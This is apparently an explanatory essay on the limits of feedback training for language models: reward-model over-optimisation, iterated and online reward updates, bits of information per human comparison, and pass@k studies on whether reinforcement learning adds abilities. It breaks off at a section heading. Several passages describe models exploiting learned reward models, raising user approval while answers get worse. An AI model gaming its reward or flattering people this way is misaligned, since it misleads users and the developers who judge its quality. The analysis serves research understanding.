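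The episode is weak evidence about capability. The model's good test results included mathematics and coding as well as chat, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had become less capable. But the episode does show that people's approval of a product can rise while the product gets worse for them, and that a company measuring mainly approval can miss the decline.

### Replacing the reward model

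New human feedback could raise the peak. When a model starts writing 2,000-word answers, its developers can ask people to compare those answers too. People will prefer the shorter ones, and a reward model trained on the new comparisons will no longer reward length for its own sake.

Gao and colleagues worked out what this could achieve. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the total gain from reinforcement learning becomes

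R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at about 1.4 when d = 2.7, and four rounds would peak at 5.4 when d = 10.9. Under this formula, the peak's height and distance both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit.

But that conclusion is built into the formula's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. Each round can then improve the model as much as the one before, so no ceiling can appear. The researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left it to others to find out when. More rounds also leave α unchanged in the formula, so even an unlimited number would not recover the improvement lost to random errors.

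Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of people. When they pushed the first round far enough, the gold score fell below zero. After retraining, the score stayed positive at the same distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed a small amount of over-optimisation after the fourth.

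The best recipe was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the language model from its original state each time. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. This fits poorly with the formula, which assumes that progress accumulates from round to round. Restarting is safer, but it discards what the model has learned, so the model has to relearn it using the improved reward model. Larger reward models narrowed the gap between the recipes, so the early flattening may partly reflect how small these models were. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

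### Updating as training goes along

Developers can update both models continuously instead of waiting for the end of a round. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind, partly because Hou and colleagues had found that more preference data helped so little. They updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model performed as well as it did with 200,000 under the usual method, in which all the comparisons come from the starting model's answers. Part of the improvement came from choosing which answers to compare.

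With earlier continuous methods, performance had tended to collapse after a certain amount of training. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Such a small change is very unlikely to have given the model new information about human preferences, so the algorithm must have at least partly caused the collapse. To an outside observer, though, the collapse would have looked much like a limit of the feedback.

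The team also projected that a million comparisons collected with their method would be as useful as a billion collected in the usual way. They got this figure by extending fitted curves well past their data, which stopped at 200,000 comparisons. The curves approach a 100% win rate by construction, so they could not have revealed a lower ceiling. Even a perfect win rate would be little evidence of how good the model could become, because the opponent was always the model's own starting version.

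Written feedback seems to make a reward model harder to exploit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing a critique of each answer and scoring it. A weaker model did the routine grading, and the researchers regularly retrained it on critiques of the latest answers.

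They compared the results with the gain from training directly on the expert's own scores. Without retraining, the weaker grader recovered 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for research plans before over-optimisation set in. With retraining on full critiques, it recovered the whole gain on both tasks, using a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans. A grader trained on the same number of story scores, without the critiques, did much worse. Each update brought it back into line with the expert, but within 200 training steps the language model was over-optimising again. So fresh labels were not enough by themselves, and their content also mattered.

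Other recent methods adjust the reward model using the language model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the reward model information from inside the language model and makes small, repeated updates. It claims this raises the "performance ceiling". *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes improving the reward model on the language model's latest answers at every step. Such updates may keep a reward model reliable as answers change, but without new human judgements, they have no obvious way to account for people disliking a new kind of answer.

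### How slowly the peak rises

A larger set of comparisons raises the peak even without new ones collected during optimization, but the gains are small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then used those models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

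Under that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. The gain grows slowly because comparisons can at most identify the best of the answers they cover, and each further improvement takes many times more comparisons. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9.

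The law also suggests that the amount of drift worth allowing, measured by the KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A million comparisons would then justify about twice as much drift as a thousand. A developer gives up some improvement by allowing less drift than this and risks going past the peak by allowing more.

Growth this slow never stops, so it isn't a ceiling. But the mathematics assumes a bell curve with no upper end, so that a better answer always exists, and it can't rule out a ceiling in fields where answer quality has a limit. The experiments also don't establish the exact law, since a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, though both fitted far better than growth in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected among a fixed model's answers rather than training it, so their law doesn't cover comparisons of a newly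 improved model's answers, which Asghari and colleagues found to be worth much more.

### Has anyone made the peak disappear?

No study here shows the peak disappearing for good. Asghari and colleagues come closest, since their method kept improving until the experiment ended, but performance might have declined in a longer run. Wolf and colleagues still found some over-optimisation after every fix they tried. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is always a learned model. That is plausible for any single reward model, but if developers can replace each one before it does harm, the model being trained may never have to pass a peak.

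All the retraining experiments also used an AI model in place of human judges. This makes them affordable and lets researchers see the true score, but it means that success can only consist of satisfying that model. When Ye and Benton recovered the whole gain, they matched what training directly on the expert's scores could do. That direct training was itself limited, because after gains of 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, the models' answers began to lose their variety and the researchers had to stop.

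## How much can be learned from each human judgement?

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less because people make mistakes. A model takes in far more information during pretraining. But a model that has already learned a great deal may need very little new information to do a task much better, so a low bit count is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems.

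### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability q and errs at random. Each comparison then carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, this comes to 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or about 0.19 bits. At that rate 50,000 comparisons carry about 9,400 bits, a little over a kilobyte.

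| How often the judge is right | Bits per comparison | Bits in 50,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 26,550 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 9,400 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 1,450 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 58 |

As a model improves, its answers may become harder to tell apart, which would move its judges down this table. About 160 comparisons at 52% provide as much information as one at 75%.

Real totals are often lower because judgements overlap. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked nine answers, the ranking produced 36 comparisons. But there are only 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so the ranking carried at most 18.5 bits. A reward model can then score millions of new answers, but its only information about people's preferences comes from those judgements and its own pretraining.

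In pretraining, a model learns from every token. In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but that a model gets only about 3 bits from each token once it predicts text well. At 3 bits per token, the 50,000 comparisons carry as much information as 3,100 tokens, or roughly 2,300 words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens.

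Pretraining text also gives the model the right word, whereas a reward only scores the model's own attempt. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, learning the right one provides about 10 bits of information, while learning whether a single guess was right provides 0.011 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Bits measure how much a message can specify, not how much ability the model gains from it. Ten error-free yes-or-no answers can pick out one skill from 1,024, however complicated that skill is. With judges who are right 75% of the time, this would take at least 53 comparisons. If the model lacked the skill and needed a million bits to acquire it, it would need at least 5.3 million comparisons from the same judges. We can therefore infer little from the number of bits until we know how much of the skill the base model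 already has.

Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which shows how little a person may need to specify. The comparisons carried at most 900 bits, about the size of 112 characters of plain text. They defined the goal, and the robot learned how to move its leg by practising in the simulator, which supplied far more information than the person did.

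The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar case for language models. Its author had accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the experience that reinforcement learning sometimes produces strong gains within ten training steps. The basic set-up that Khatri and colleagues used graded 768 answers per step, so ten steps would supply at most 7,680 bits.

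The post's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining concerns which word comes next and little concerns whether a task gets done, while a verdict of success or failure is entirely about the task. As evidence, the author notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers gives a signal on every token yet works less well than reinforcement learning. The author also concedes that a few bits of information about the task can change an existing model slightly but could not teach a model language from scratch. The author calls all this speculative and offers no measurements.

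The explanation fits human judgement less well because it assumes that the reward captures exactly what the developer wants. When a person prefers an answer because it is longer or friendlier, part of that bit reflects length or tone. The quality of the judgements could therefore matter more than their number, and a model may learn more from 1,000 judgements by someone who checks the facts than from 50,000 by people who skim.

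### One bit for a month's work

Ord's essay is mainly about reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before an automatic check marks the result. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. If each attempt yields one bit, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with 3 in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt would need about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

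He expected the problem to get worse because the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every seven months. He quoted Steve Newman, who writes about AI, on how slowly a model would learn from projects that each last a month and yield a single bit of information.

A judgement of whether the model succeeded provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only when the model succeeds about half the time. When the model succeeds 99% of the time, each judgement provides about 0.08 bits on average, so making a competent model dependable is especially slow.

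Human judgements have the same problem and are more expensive. When someone who is right 75% of the time compares two 500-token chat answers, the comparison provides about 0.00019 bits per token, roughly twice Ord's limit for R1. But an expert might need several days to compare two month-long projects, and their choice would still carry at most one bit.

Ord acknowledged that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that he did not measure what models do learn. He also noted that a reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that much internet text is hardly worth learning. His best guess as to why reasoning models had improved so much despite these limits was that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. He therefore expected fewer of the unplanned abilities that had surprised even the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

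In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that using 100 times more computation when a model is answering helps as much as using 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. He thought companies had managed such large increases in reinforcement learning only because they started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 3.75% of its pretraining computation. Another 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times as much computation as the pretraining.

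Low information per token does not by itself explain such a small gain. If the model learned 10,000 times less from each token, it would need 10,000 times more computation to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase in computation would still add as many points as before. The gain from a tenfold increase shrinks only if the information per token drops as training goes on, which could happen if attempts get longer. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more computation allows only 10 times as many attempts.

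In reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and points out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. The first objection applies to any trend drawn from a handful of models, including a more hopeful one. Falling costs make slow methods more affordable but would not raise a ceiling.

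### Scaling curves from automatic checks

Measuring whole training runs avoids having to guess how much a bit of information is worth. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL study fits a curve with an explicit ceiling, A, to each run. The rewards came from maths problems with known answers and, in one experiment, from code as well.

Khatri and colleagues found that A depended on much more than the reward. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised A. Larger batches of answers also raised A. A bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher A than the 8-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments, and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Three repeats of one run gave an error margin of about 0.02 for A, so small differences between methods mean little.

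Two of the team's improvements make sense given how much information each problem provides. The team left a problem out of the update when every attempt at it succeeded or every attempt failed, because the training algorithm learns only from differences between attempts. They also permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised A when the team first tested them. But undoing any one improvement in the finished recipe mostly changed the speed of learning and left A about the same.

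Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes gains that continued over thousands of training steps. The gains were log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of points. The base model had seen no examples of reasoning to copy. For science and mathematics, the developers compared the model's final answers with known ones, sometimes using an AI judge to decide whether the two matched. For programming problems, they ran tests on its answers. For larger software tasks, they used tests from real projects, along with some AI feedback on qualities that tests miss. They drew about 266,000 usable problems for these larger tasks from 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub.

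Some of the runs behind this trend collapsed, and the developers restarted by training a fresh copy of the model on successful answers from the failed run. They also switched to newer base models and raised the limit on answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The results therefore show that a team could keep a model improving, but not that any one fixed method would have done so.

They also bear on Ord's guess about narrow skills. Adding science and maths problems to the software training improved the model's software work and tool use, but the software tasks had no effect on its science and maths.

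A log-linear trend is compatible with a ceiling. The slow method in the earlier invented example, with its ceiling of 80%, would have a pass rate of 35% after 3,333 hours, 50% after 10,000 and 65% after 30,000. Each tripling adds 15 points, so the curve looks straight up to there, but the next two triplings add only 9 and 4 points. Cheng and colleagues fitted both log-linear curves and curves with a ceiling to their own runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. Both also predicted results well at up to twice the computation in mathematics, with more scatter in coding and planning. They note that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most teams' computing budgets.

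### Why the curves transfer only partly

A checker marks every new attempt at little cost for as long as training lasts. ScaleRL used its extra computation to make repeated passes through the same set of about 53,000 problems, excluding 1,000 kept for testing, and each pass produced new attempts and new verdicts. At 768 verdicts per step, it had collected more verdicts after 66 steps than a set of 50,000 human comparisons contains. The longest run had 7,400 steps.

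People cannot judge answers at that rate, and the reward model used in their place can be over-optimised. A checker stays equally accurate as the model improves, but human judges may become less accurate and so move down the table above. A pass rate has a fixed meaning, while a rising approval rate may reflect better answers or more persuasive ones.

Microsoft AI used both kinds of reward. It trained a separate version of its model for helpfulness and safety, using AI judges, automatic checks and a reward model built entirely on human preferences. The log-linear results come from the science and software training, not from this version. In an audit, the reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. The developers therefore gave the minimum reward to any response that failed a separate safety check, however well it scored otherwise.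 Microsoft AI also found automatic checks harder to exploit and less sensitive to repeated use of the same prompts.

The engineering lessons probably carry over to training with a reward model. The same sort of algorithm maximises the reward whether a checker or a reward model provides it, so numerical errors and badly chosen batches can hold back either kind of training. The fitted values of A are specific to one model, one set of problems and one kind of reward, so they do not carry over.

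### Asking better questions

Choosing comparisons whose outcome is hard to predict can yield more information per judgement. If a reward model gives a 95% probability that a person will prefer one answer, the person's choice provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average. When the model's prediction is close to even because its training data lacked similar answers, the choice can improve later predictions. It improves them very little if people are themselves evenly split, because each choice is then close to a coin toss.

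Asghari and colleagues therefore gave their reward model several output layers, whose predictions can differ. A difference indicates that the model lacks information, so the method uses these differences to choose which answers to compare. This selection helped reduce the number of comparisons needed to less than a tenth of the usual number. A separate reward model stood in for the human judge. It had learned from real human feedback and was much larger than the model it was judging. Its choices included random variation, as human choices do, but were not affected by fatigue.

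Their projection that a million comparisons could replace a billion implies that each ordinary comparison contributes, on average, at most a thousandth of a bit of useful information, since no comparison can carry more than one bit. Such a low figure may be plausible because ordinary comparisons all come from the starting model's answers. After the first few hundred thousand, another choice between two mediocre answers may add almost no information about how to write a much better one.

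### Learning from what users say

Written feedback can carry far more information than a choice between answers. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for feedback in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. In about 26.5% of the messages, users retried a request and included some feedback on the last answer. Only 1.25% of messages were praise. After the fifth turn, users retried with feedback in 83% of messages.

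These messages averaged 272 characters, or very roughly 70 tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is about 200 bits, a thousand times as much as a comparison provides when the judge is right 75% of the time. Much of that information will be irrelevant to the quality of the answer, and the model can use the rest only if it can interpret the text.

Jin and colleagues turned the messages into training data in two ways, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

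- In the first, the model rewrote its unsatisfactory answer in the light of the user's reply, and then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The team threw out rewrites that a reward model scored below the original.
- The second needed no reply from the user. The model summarised what each user seemed to like from earlier conversations and wrote 64 answers to a request. A reward model that had read the summary picked the best and the worst, and the language model trained on that pair.

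The first method ends with an ordinary preference comparison, but the comparison contains extra information because the better answer was written using the user's comment. Without such a comment, a labeller can only choose between the answers the model happened to produce.

The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. With the second, the model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test that adjusts for answer length, beating every alternative the team tried. Reinforcement learning on the pairs worked better than imitating the preferred answers, and filtering out poor-quality data was essential.

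The reasoning result comes from simulated conversations, because the team had no public collection of people discussing hard problems with a model. The team took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems in which human labellers had already marked the faulty steps. A simulated user then said something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. In a ten-step solution, naming the faulty step provides up to 3.3 bits of information. That is a modest amount, but it lets the model keep the correct steps and rework the bad one. Few real users, however, would check a proof line by line.

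The chat data also had a mismatch. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers had Llama write new ones but kept the users' original replies, so some complaints were paired with answers the users had never seen. The model may have learned less from these than it would have from complaints about its own mistakes.

Ye and Benton found a similar result with written critiques of stories and research plans, which needed far fewer expert judgements to reach the same gain. Together, these results suggest that the one-bit limit is mostly a limit of preference comparisons. They do not show how much a model could improve with richer feedback, because neither study trained one until comments stopped helping.

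### Tasks that happen only once

Richer feedback helps only if there are attempts to give feedback on. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that many important tasks offer too few. He began by asking why progress in computer use, where AI agents operate websites and ordinary software, had been much slower than in coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item.

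His explanation was that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run thousands of identical attempts in parallel and see which actions worked. A thousand agents can each get their own copy of a software project, but they cannot all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers can build copies of websites instead, which Patel described as slow and labour-intensive. Microsoft AI had already automated part of this kind of work. Its system used plain-English descriptions to generate more than 150 simulated services, such as travel booking and stock control, with about 130,000 tasks. Patel expected that computer use might soon be solved this way. His stronger examples were building a company, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. These can take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one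 speech changed to find out whether it mattered.

Experts could rate thousands of campaign plans before any are carried out, but Silver and Sutton expect such prejudgements to impose a ceiling. Waiting for results avoids that problem but yields very few judgements. Users' comments don't solve this, because a user can say at once that an answer lacks statistics but cannot say whether a business plan will work.

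Patel said AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will give models a general ability to plan and learn, which would then work on tasks that happen only once. He called this an open question. As a reason for doubt, he cited a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may do worse on long inputs if they trained only on shorter ones. If skill does not carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office exercises to founding a company. This evidence is suggestive at most, and Patel admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark.

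On this view, the underlying weakness is that models need far more examples than people do. In an essay earlier that month, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubted that training had become much more data-efficient in recent years, and attributed most progress to more and better data. Some products do learn from their users. Cursor, a code editor, updates its autocomplete model based on which suggested edits programmers accept. But it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, and they all train the model on the same task. A single company that wants an AI agent to learn its own procedures has far fewer examples.

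Patel thought self-distillation might help. An agent works on a project for a week and keeps everything it has seen in its context, the text it can consult while answering. Developers then train the underlying model to make the same predictions without that context. This gives a training signal on every token and needs no automatic check. He also suggested that an agent could build its own simulation of a job and practise in it, though he considered this much more speculative.

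Human judgement still has a role in Patel's essay. At the end of the week, the user gives the agent a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and only a thumbs up leads to training. That verdict carries at most one bit, but it decides whether the model keeps the week's learning, most of which came from documents, colleagues and failed attempts. If the user approved bad work, the model would keep that too.

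## Does feedback training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Feedback training seems mostly to make language models more reliable. In many experiments, the starting model could already produce the right answer given enough attempts, and training made it do so more often. But in a few experiments with long training or with tools, the trained model produced answers that the starting model did not give in dozens or hundreds of attempts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards rather than human feedback.

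If feedback training only makes a base model more likely to do things it could already do, pretraining sets the ceiling. Several people who build or study these models believe something close to this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes methods other than pretraining as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data.

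### Counting attempts

An ordinary test score cannot settle this. If a model's score rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now solve consistently what it used to solve now and then. Researchers therefore give a model many attempts at each problem and check whether any of them succeeds. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

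pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 7.6%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. With only one attempt, the model would almost certainly fail.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts | At least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | over 99.9% |
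| 0.01% | 2.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 1% |

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 90 problems out of 100 and no chance of solving the other 10. It scores 0.9% with one attempt per problem and about 83% with 256. If training raises the chance to 60% on 70 of the problems but reduces it to almost zero on the other 30, the model will score 42% with one attempt and about 70% with 256. The usual test, which allows one attempt, would show a large improvement even though the model can now solve fewer of the problems in 256 attempts.

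### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in models trained on verifiable rewards, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The tests ranged from school word problems to AIME, the American mathematics competition.

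The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. Another trained model led by nearly 30% at first but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding and in questions about images, though the starting models for those tests had already been through instruction training.

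Lucky guesses could produce this result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. Among the word problems the base model solved, there were 25 it got right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of those, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. On AIME, where the samples were tiny, the counts were five out of six for the base model and four out of six for the trained one. The coding results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every unit test.

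Yue and colleagues also measured how much probability the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already plausibly produce them. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

The result is persuasive for the models tested, which were small or medium-sized and mostly trained for a fairly short time. But a high pass@k is of little use without a way to find the right attempt. A programmer can run 128 programs against the tests and keep the one that works, but someone with 128 different pieces of legal advice is not much better off than with one. In such fields, training that makes good answers more common may provide most of what a user could want.

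### Problems gained and problems lost

An overall score can hide changes in which problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solved as training went on, so pass@256 showed no gain. Restricting training to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This suggests that some of the narrowing comes from training for too long on problems the model can already solve.

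Some of the newly solved problems may reflect chance rather than training, though. If a base model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. A second set of 256 attempts would then have about a 40% chance of including at least one success, even without any training. Rerunning the untrained model on the same problems would show how many of the gains come from chance.

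*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. Problems this easy are a weak test of what training can add. In a separate run, the researchers found that brief training had mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. But when they trained it for 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a real gain in reasoning.

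### Training for longer

Perhaps most studies stopped training too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They also periodically reset the reference model, from which the drift penalty is measured, so that the penalty would not hold the model near its starting point.

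On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k barely rose or even fell. Yue and colleagues would have predicted this, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

ProRL started from a model that had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, rather than from a plain base model. A model can also fail every attempt at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle because it writes its answers in the wrong format for the checker, and learning the format is a much smaller achievement than learning to solve the puzzle. I don't expect formatting to explain all the gains, but pass@k cannot distinguish between these two kinds of learning unless someone reads the failed attempts.

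Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran a similar experiment on a trillion-parameter model, again with verifiable rewards. They report that training first widened the range of problems the model could solve, in a phase they call discovery. During a long sharpening phase that followed, the model improved within that range. If other large models behave similarly, a researcher who measures only the later phase will conclude that training adds nothing new. The second phase also counts against the most hopeful reading of ProRL, since the range stopped widening while training continued.

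The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that training mostly makes a base model succeed more often at tasks it can already do, but may also produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

### Agents that can look things up

Repeated attempts are a less complete test for an agent, a model that can use tools and act on the results. For example, if asked "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent limited to one search can find the director's name but cannot then look up the nationality. A thousand fresh attempts with one search each will not help.

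Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore vary both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each attempt, T. They define two kinds of improvement:

- Capability expansion means that the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the starting agent could not solve with unlimited attempts at the same T.
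- Efficiency improvement means that both agents can solve a problem, but the trained one is more likely to do so on a single attempt.

The experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. One copy trained with reinforcement learning on 200 questions with known answers, and another learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each agent then had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of searching where a search tool was available.

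| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved by starting model | Solved after imitation | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the two agents performed about equally when given one attempt, but the agent trained by reinforcement learning pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when they have to combine several steps.

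Their numbers are too small to support that conclusion on their own. The lead of 81 to 77 comes from five problems gained and one lost, and six coin tosses would produce five or more heads about 11% of the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation missed, while imitation solved only one that reinforcement learning missed, a split that chance would produce about 1% of the time. Both copies of the agent trained on the same questions, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught it more than imitation did.

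Zhai and colleagues also found that training made the agent favour strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement came from what it did with the information it found rather than from what it searched for. This suggests that an agent can solve a new problem by getting better at steps it already uses.

They define expansion by what the starting agent could do with unlimited attempts, but tested it with only 64. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 more than half the time.

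### A proof about answers with no probability

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that RLHF cannot take a model beyond the capacity of its base model. They say that a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, an answer that has zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, however good the reward model is.

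The reasoning is sound, but it almost never applies, because language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero. By this definition, nearly every language model already has the capacity to answer nearly every question.

An untrained network also gives every possible output a nonzero probability. If it chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would produce any particular 500-token proof with probability 10^−2,500. If a nonzero probability were enough to count as having a capacity, pretraining would add no capacity either, so this definition cannot show that RLHF adds none.

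In practice, the number of attempts sets the limit. Suppose developers sample 16 answers to a problem on each of 100 passes through the training set, or 1,600 answers per problem. An answer with a probability of one in 1,600 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, while an answer with a probability of one in a million has a 0.16% chance. Trial and error will almost never reinforce the second answer directly.

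It can still reach that answer indirectly. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it finds the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 50%, the model will find the proof about once in a thousand attempts, often enough for training to reinforce it. At 90% per step, it will succeed 35% of the time. This is compatible with the formula for RLHF, which describes the best possible result for a given prompt, not how training gets there.

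### Exam scores before and after human feedback

The experiments so far used automatic checks. For human feedback, the clearest comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

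Multiple-choice exams suit a base model unusually well. OpenAI put worked examples in the prompt, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give and so removed much of RLHF's advantage. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essay questions because it thought the ability to follow instructions would have favoured the RLHF version.

Human feedback made a large difference on another test in the same report, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite people to repeat common misconceptions. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but its score rose considerably after RLHF. The model had probably read both the misconceptions and the corrections during pretraining. If so, RLHF taught it which to repeat without adding much new knowledge, which is also mostly how InstructGPT improved with its labellers' feedback.

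The exam result is good evidence that OpenAI's feedback in 2023 added little academic ability. It does not establish that a ceiling exists, because OpenAI reported one comparison and did not test whether more feedback, or feedback from specialists, would have raised the score.

Training with human feedback can do more than bring out existing skills. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The robot had no pretraining, so its skill had to come from people's comparisons and its own practice.

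### What DeepSeek-R1 added

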